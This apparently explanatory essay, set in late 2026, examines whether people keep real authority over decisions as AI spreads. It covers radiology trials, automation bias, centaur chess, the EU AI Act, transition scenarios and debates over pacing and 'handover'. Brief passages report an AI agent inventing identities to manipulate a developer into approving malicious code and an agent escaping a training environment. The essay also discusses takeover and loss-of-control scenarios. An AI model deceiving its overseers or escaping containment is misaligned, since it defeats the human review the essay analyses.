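The engineer's main constraint is time. If an engineer contributes eight times as much code with AI, as engineers at Anthropic do, but still spends two hours a day on review, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Automatic tests can make up for some of that, though less if the same AI wrote them. The system under review may also pressure the reviewer, as when an Anthropic agent invented identities to talk a developer into approving malicious code.

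Voters can always reject a chatbot's advice, because nobody else can cast their ballots. But people ask a chatbot about a candidate because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a wrong one. Friends give bad advice too, but their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. If millions of voters consult the same few models, one model's mistake can push many of them in the same direction.

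The official can have the least effective authority of the four. In one American program that selected patients for extra care, the designers used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. When researchers simulated a version based on illness itself, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Staff could have refused any single recommendation, but they could not have found the mistake by reviewing individual files, because it was in the program's goal.

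Sánchez describes a similar blind spot involving a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside review of more than 38,000 hospital stays found that the program missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Doctors had not noticed because they saw the alarms one patient at a time.

### What radiologists do with the advice

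Breast screening provides the best evidence on how people use AI in decisions that matter. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared two ways of reading scans. In the usual practice, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported system, AI first estimated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

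Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer. Cancers found between screenings numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Gommers said that the study did not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

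The radiologists could ignore any mark the software made on a scan, but the software determined how many of them read it. Only one radiologist read each low-risk scan, so there was no second reader to catch a mistake. The people who run the screening programme chose this arrangement and can undo it, so they have effective authority over it. The trial found that reading with AI support improved on reading by two radiologists. It doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because it had no group in which AI read the scans alone.

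A study of routine screening at 12 German sites recorded how often radiologists' assessments differed from those of AI software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with AI. The software labelled some scans normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again.

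| | Radiologist cleared the scan, AI raised an alert | AI labelled the scan normal, radiologist was suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| What happened | Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts | All went to a meeting of radiologists |
| Women called back for more tests | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts. About one in five of those they accepted led to a cancer diagnosis. When radiologists overruled the software's "normal" label, they found a cancer about one time in 400, for a total of 20 women. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, instead of 17.6 per cent, and 15 per cent fewer women would have been called back. By this measure, overruling the "normal" label added very little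 to overall detection.

Radiologists also reject good advice from AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. In 13 of those cases, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark.

People also accept bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced gave the right rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would get wrong, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to clinics. In a smaller British study, readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided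 but 39 per cent when they used an AI that had failed to mark them.

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for this tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence, but the tendency may not be specific to machines. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. Warning people does not reliably prevent the bias. When 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI received advice with deliberate errors, their reasoning still got worse. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

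Relying on AI might also weaken the skill needed to overrule it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The comparison covered a few months, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the effect is real, a hospital's doctors could keep the right to overrule AI and still lose much of their ability to tell when they should.

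### When a person makes the result better or worse

People often use the term "human–AI partnership" for two different claims. One is that a person does better with AI than without it. The other, usually called synergy, is that the pair does better than either could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested both claims by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

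The pairs clearly beat people working alone, by 0.64 on a scale (Hedges' *g*) that measures the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of scores. But they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, by 0.23. If only performance mattered, it would on average have been better to use just the stronger partner.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered the result by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. At recognising birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the pair scored 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the pair scored 69, which was worse than the AI alone. In more than 95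 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves.

Human review also becomes less useful as the machine improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 per cent of a system's mistakes but wrongly overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers. The table shows the outcome for 10,000 yes-or-no decisions.

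| System's accuracy alone | Mistakes corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,200 | 400 | 88% |
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 300 | 475 | 93.3% |
| 99% | 60 | 495 | 94.7% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but stops helping once the system's accuracy passes about 92 per cent, because too few mistakes are left to catch. The reviewer would help the 99 per cent system only by spoiling no more than about one correct answer in 165. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a cancer does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer who lowers the overall accuracy might still be worth having.

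Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and found the same pattern in 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review also takes time, so many of the systems in these papers are probably much weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

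The human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI each handled a different part of the job. That makes sense, since people who do only the parts they are better at have fewer chances to spoil the rest. But this finding is a correlation across very different experiments, and dividing the work this way helps only while people are still better at some parts.

In a trial with 50 doctors, those given access to GPT-4 did not clearly benefit from it, even though the model did better alone. Doctors with access scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. The trial did not test that explanation, but it fits the condition that people can keep authority over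 a cleverer adviser only if checking its work is easier than doing it.

### How the partnership in chess ended

After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he proposed a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. He played the first such match in León, Spain, in June 1998, drawing 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed teams of any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs skilled at using chess software won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters.

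*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that these teams, known as centaurs, beat both the best people and the best machines of the time. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later compared their moves with the choices of a stronger program from 2013. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, centaurs account for 85 of the 100 performances from those years that matched the program most closely. Their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors, but much of the difference came from one series of computer matches, which allowed more thinking time.

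In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what a person could add to a chess program. The person could steer the search towards promising moves, notice where two programs differed and have them search deeper, manage the clock, and set traps for an opponent's program. As the programs improved, most of these advantages became harder to exploit, and people stopped being useful in the fastest games first. By 2013, some players thought that people no longer added anything in games of 90 minutes a side either, though they still did with a day for each move.

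At a freestyle chess tournament in 2017, a program playing alone came first, and the best centaur, a team of human and program, came third. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) reported that a program had taken over the last human job, which was choosing between programs when their advice conflicted. In games of ordinary length, humans had been useful partners to programs for about 15 years.

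Shoresh's simulations suggest that a lack of human insight may not be why it ended. He combined a program trained to imitate people with a much stronger chess engine and found that the pair could in principle do better than either alone. But the pair needs a manager to choose when to follow each program. A network that Shoresh trained to make this choice, without any chess expertise, did so better than a human expert.

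*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, draws a more hopeful lesson, that the human contribution moves instead of disappearing. Results in chess came to depend less on skill at the game and more on skill at selecting, tuning and governing engines. Something similar is happening in AI research, where people supervise the quarter or so of Anthropic's work that Claude now leads. But chess also shows that a machine can later take over the supervision, at least where the result is easy to score.

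### Decisions that turn on values, responsibility or consent

The rules of chess fix a goal that nobody disputes, but many important decisions have no such goal. In the German study, overruling the software's "normal" label meant calling back about 95 women for each cancer found, compared with fewer than three for accepted alerts. A machine can estimate both numbers better than a person can, but a more accurate estimate doesn't settle whether finding one cancer justifies frightening 94 healthy women, which is a question about what matters.

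Other decisions require someone to answer for them. A person can explain a decision to those it harmed, pay compensation or lose a job over it. This works only if the person responsible really had a choice. Under current law, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following an AI's wrong recommendation, but may also be liable for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that cite AI as a possible factor. If doctors learn that agreeing with the software is safer for them, they will still be blamed for decisions they no longer really make.

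Consent is the clearest difference from chess, because the person's choice is part of what makes the outcome acceptable, and a cleverer machine can't replace that choice. A program might predict with 99 per cent accuracy whether a patient would agree to an operation, but a surgeon who relied on the prediction would still have operated without permission. Even a perfect election forecast would not give the predicted winner a right to govern.

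These reasons protect people's authority less than they seem to. Most decisions mix values with facts, and when a decision depends mostly on facts, a person who decides only the value part may be left choosing between options that an AI drew up. If the AI leaves out the best option or misdescribes the drawbacks, the person is free to choose only in a formal sense. People can also consent to delegate decisions, as they do when they let a fund manager invest their savings. They can keep effective authority as long as they can see how the manager is doing and take their money back.

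Insisting on human judgement in every case can also lead to deaths, if the reviewer in the last row of the table is typical. It often does less harm to keep control over the goals, check a sample of the results and make sure decisions can be reversed. For example, a screening programme could let software clear the scans it rates least suspicious, while people decide how many missed cancers they will tolerate and end the arrangement if the software misses more. People would then make fewer decisions, but they would still make the ones that govern the rest.

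### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets unusually detailed rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and public benefits. The current wording, on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, requires providers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities can be exempt if this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

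None of this applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October. One reason was that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

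Once in force, Article 14 will address three of the four tests: understanding, refusal and reversal. It leaves the goal to whoever defines the system's intended purpose, so it would not by itself have caught the program that used spending as a measure of illness. It also requires only that systems be designed so that people can oversee them. Because it sets no minimum time for a decision, an official with 200 files a day could have a clear display, an override button and a warning about automation bias, and still approve everything.

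The duty to make people aware of automation bias looks particularly weak, given how the trained doctors fared. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, finds the duty hard to enforce and argues that the law's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. In a hospital, for example, staffing may affect the bias more than anything the system shows on screen.

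Effective authority is easier to measure than to legislate for. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the software and testing how well they perform without it. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the software is excellent or that clinicians are not reading its recommendations. An inspector could find out which by slipping recommendations with known errors into an official's daily files and counting how many the official rejects.

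## How the transition could unfold and end

Nobody knows whether people will keep effective authority (the power to understand, refuse and reverse decisions) once AI does most intellectual work. The table compares the main accounts of the transition. Some could come true one after another, or in different places at once.

| Account | How long it lasts | What people still decide | What ends it | Early sign |
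|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adoption | Decades | Nearly everything | Perhaps nothing, as AI becomes part of normal life | New abilities take years to change how organisations work |
| Gentle singularity | Years, with no clear start or finish | The goals, and how widely to share the gains | Superintelligence, without an obvious break | Each new ability amazes people and then becomes routine |
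| Short transition inside laboratories | Months to a few years | Whether a few companies carry on | AI that people cannot control | AI leads a fast-growing share of AI research |
| Amplified human intelligence | Unknown | Everything, if amplified people count as people | The machine half stops needing the human half | Teams of people and machines keep beating machines alone |
| Gradual disempowerment | Years to decades | Less and less, though their formal rights remain | People can no longer win back lost influence | Institutions depend less on people's work and taxes |

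### Gradual change with people in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly as a "normal technology", think that more and more of people's work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes theirs as one of two schools of thought, in which society has a chance to adapt and the usual tools of public policy should work. OpenAI thinks that AI of roughly present ability fits this view and should spread everywhere with little extra regulation, but that the other school applies to superintelligence. Offices and hospitals could therefore keep adopting AI in the ordinary way for years while much faster change happened inside the laboratories.

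In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman expects superintelligence but thinks its arrival will feel manageable, because exponential progress looks vertical looking forwards and flat looking back. He says people should first make sure that AI does what they collectively want in the long run, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

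A gradual transition would make those tasks easier because people could learn from each system before building the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with a world in which AGI arrives in one jump and developers can only practise for that moment. OpenAI once expected such a jump, so it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now releases systems step by step to give society time to adjust.

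Gradual adjustment works only if each new system resembles the last and the public sees it soon enough. People are adjusting to models that AI companies have already surpassed internally. Getting used to a change also doesn't give people control over it, and they might get used to losing influence as easily as they got used to chatbots.

### A short transition inside a few laboratories

Christiano told Patel that the risk of AI taking over within the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at one in three. If only a superintelligence could take over, these estimates imply that, without such precautions, there is a more than 30% chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence built within the year.

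Paul Christiano fears that a company that noticed trouble halfway through an intelligence explosion would find it very hard to slow down. If it kept a dangerous system locked away, someone would probably steal the system or the methods for building it. He also doubts that companies' risk assessments are good enough to reveal trouble. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his message as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can.

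Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. He told Patel that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. He and Erdil disagree about the odds of an intelligence explosion, how AIs would treat people if they vastly outnumbered and outthought us, and whether it matters that today's AIs are mostly pretty nice. Their behaviour is some evidence of how a superintelligence would act, but people can still retrain today's AIs or switch them off, and might not be able to do that to a superintelligence.

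In this account, a few executives and researchers make the important decisions, along with governments if they find out in time. Outsiders would need information from inside the companies. Anthropic has proposed publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own risk teams have. The figures would have to come out often, because the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose so quickly in 2026 that an annual report could miss most of a short transition.

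### Amplifying people instead

Vinge's 1993 essay offered an alternative in which people become superhuman themselves. He called it intelligence amplification and thought it would be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. It had also begun without anyone calling it that, since every improvement in people's access to information adds a little to their natural intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Among other projects, he suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov played his first such match.

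Vinge did not think amplifying human intelligence was safe. Humans evolved to compete, sometimes to the death, and a greatly amplified person might be more dangerous than a machine built without those instincts. Amplification could also divide people into those who had it and those who did not.

Musk expects superintelligence to leave humans "like pet Labradors", but he still supports technology that would link brains to computers and so keep people ahead (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

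When people amplify their intelligence by working with a machine, the machine improves much faster than the person. If a biological brain working at its present speed had to do a tenth of the work on every problem, no computer could make the pair more than ten times as fast as the person alone. A machine working without a human partner would not have this limit. In chess, teams of people and programs kept their advantage for about 15 years, and AI is now improving far faster than chess programs did. Amplification might still help people understand and check what machines propose, even after it stopped helping them compete.

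### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion or an AI that wants power. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental progress would be enough, because it could slowly erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government. Their reasoning fits into five steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
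2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition will push firms and governments to make the substitution, even if their leaders have misgivings.
4. As institutions need people less, they will respond less to what people want, and votes and laws will not fully make up for this.
5. Losing influence in one area will make it harder to defend in others, until people cannot win it back.

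Automation would weaken people's leverage over their government. A general strike forces a government to listen when people do nearly all of a country's work, because it brings the country to a halt, but the government could wait out a strike if machines did 95 per cent of the work.

States that live on oil revenue provide some support for the first premise. They need little tax from their citizens, and many give them little say in government. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners vote and live among workers who expect to grow old. Their treatment therefore does not show how a government would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

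The second premise is open to all the doubts about slow adoption and missing abilities, and American job figures do not yet show AI replacing workers on a large scale. The premise does not itself predict poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does trace a path to poverty, in which AI spreads, people lose their jobs and then they cannot afford basic necessities. Generous payments to everyone would block that path, but they would not restore people's influence, since those who live on a payment depend on whoever sets it.

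Competition is the best-supported premise. Amodei, who says he wants people to stay in charge, told CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Still, governments sometimes override competitive pressure, as when most countries banned child labour even though it was profitable.

One objection to the fourth premise is that AI systems that do what their users want should strengthen ordinary people, who could all have an expert lawyer, lobbyist and accountant. The usual reply is that obedient AI systems can still produce a result that nobody wanted, just as a traffic jam can form when every car goes where its driver steers it. If a few people owned most of the AI systems, only they would keep their influence. That would concentrate human power rather than take it from humanity as a whole, though for most people the result would be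 much the same.

The last premise looks the weakest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But people who are losing their livelihoods may interrupt it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. So the public is already resisting, while it still has its jobs and votes. The argument succeeds only if that resistance fails or fades.

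The conclusion may be improbable even if each step is plausible. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. That would still be a very high chance of permanent disempowerment. Governments could measure the early steps by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of their own revenue that comes from taxing work. Kulveit and colleagues call for such data, along with international coordination and extensive regulation.

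### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

How long the transition lasts depends partly on how fast people choose to develop AI. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He added that progress "will still seem fast".

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed setting the pace by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

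Their suggested yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward the week before, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each fragment of text that came next. If *p* is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely fragments. A better model might have a perplexity of 4. Pretraining loss, which researchers usually quote, is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A limit would forbid companies from training a model to a perplexity below an agreed number.

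Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. OpenAI wants shared rules because caution puts a company that acts alone at a disadvantage. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

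Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected that loss describes a model only after the first stage of training and does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of capability. A limit on loss would have treated the two models as equals, and it would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems.

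Companies could also cheat by making a model's perplexity worse without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler trick. If a model gave one text fragment in a thousand a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and was otherwise unchanged, its perplexity would be about 26 per cent worse.

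Larsen and colleagues also worry about progress that builds up unused. Suppose a company's methods become twice as efficient every three months while a limit stops it from using them. When the limit ends a year later, the company can make a sixteenfold jump in efficiency. Anyone who stole the methods could make the jump sooner. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a delay is useful unless the later rush does more harm than the extra time did good, and because an imperfect standard can be improved.

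### Pausing the algorithms, and "AI 2040"

Christiano proposes a pause on better algorithms until the companies can protect their secrets. The pause would prevent that build-up. Without it, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and an American company that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk stopping. The main difficulty is verifying the pause. Inspectors can find a data centre, but a better training method may exist only in a researcher's head or in a small experiment that looks like ordinary work. A political objection, raised in Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil, is that if companies paused now, "people still won't understand what's at stake".

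In July, Kokotajlo's group published "AI 2040", a plan that calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if development had continued at full speed, but the United States and China agree to slow down. They make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither has to race for fear that the other is racing in secret.

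Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses five problems, in order of importance: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment and bioterrorism. He ranks concentration of power so high because even perfectly obedient superintelligences could let one chief executive dominate a government.

The plan depends on two rival governments trusting an agreement, and the scenario assumes that the US government follows the group's advice. Kokotajlo now partly regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. The plan would also start too late if his forecast is right. He expects superintelligence in 2027, but in the scenario American presidential candidates debate the plan in 2028 and the winner carries it out.

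His colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate afterwards. If China refused a deal, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop superhuman AI first and that companies can build it safely. They disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. America's lead over China might allow a year or two for this work, but Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any lead could last.

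### Whether people should ever hand over decisions

All these proposals are meant to keep people in control, but in November the companies' leaders argued about what being in control means. Mills reported on the 25th that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, insisting on driving causes avoidable deaths.

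Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and said that only some who hold it think a handover would be good.

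Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

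Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Amodei has a point, since OpenAI and Meta are also building agents that do more and more without supervision.

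His distinction is clear for a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and voters can ban the vehicle. It is much less clear for a possible economy described in his own 2024 essay, in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans". A machine could complete that task from beginning to end, but it would be governing by doing so.
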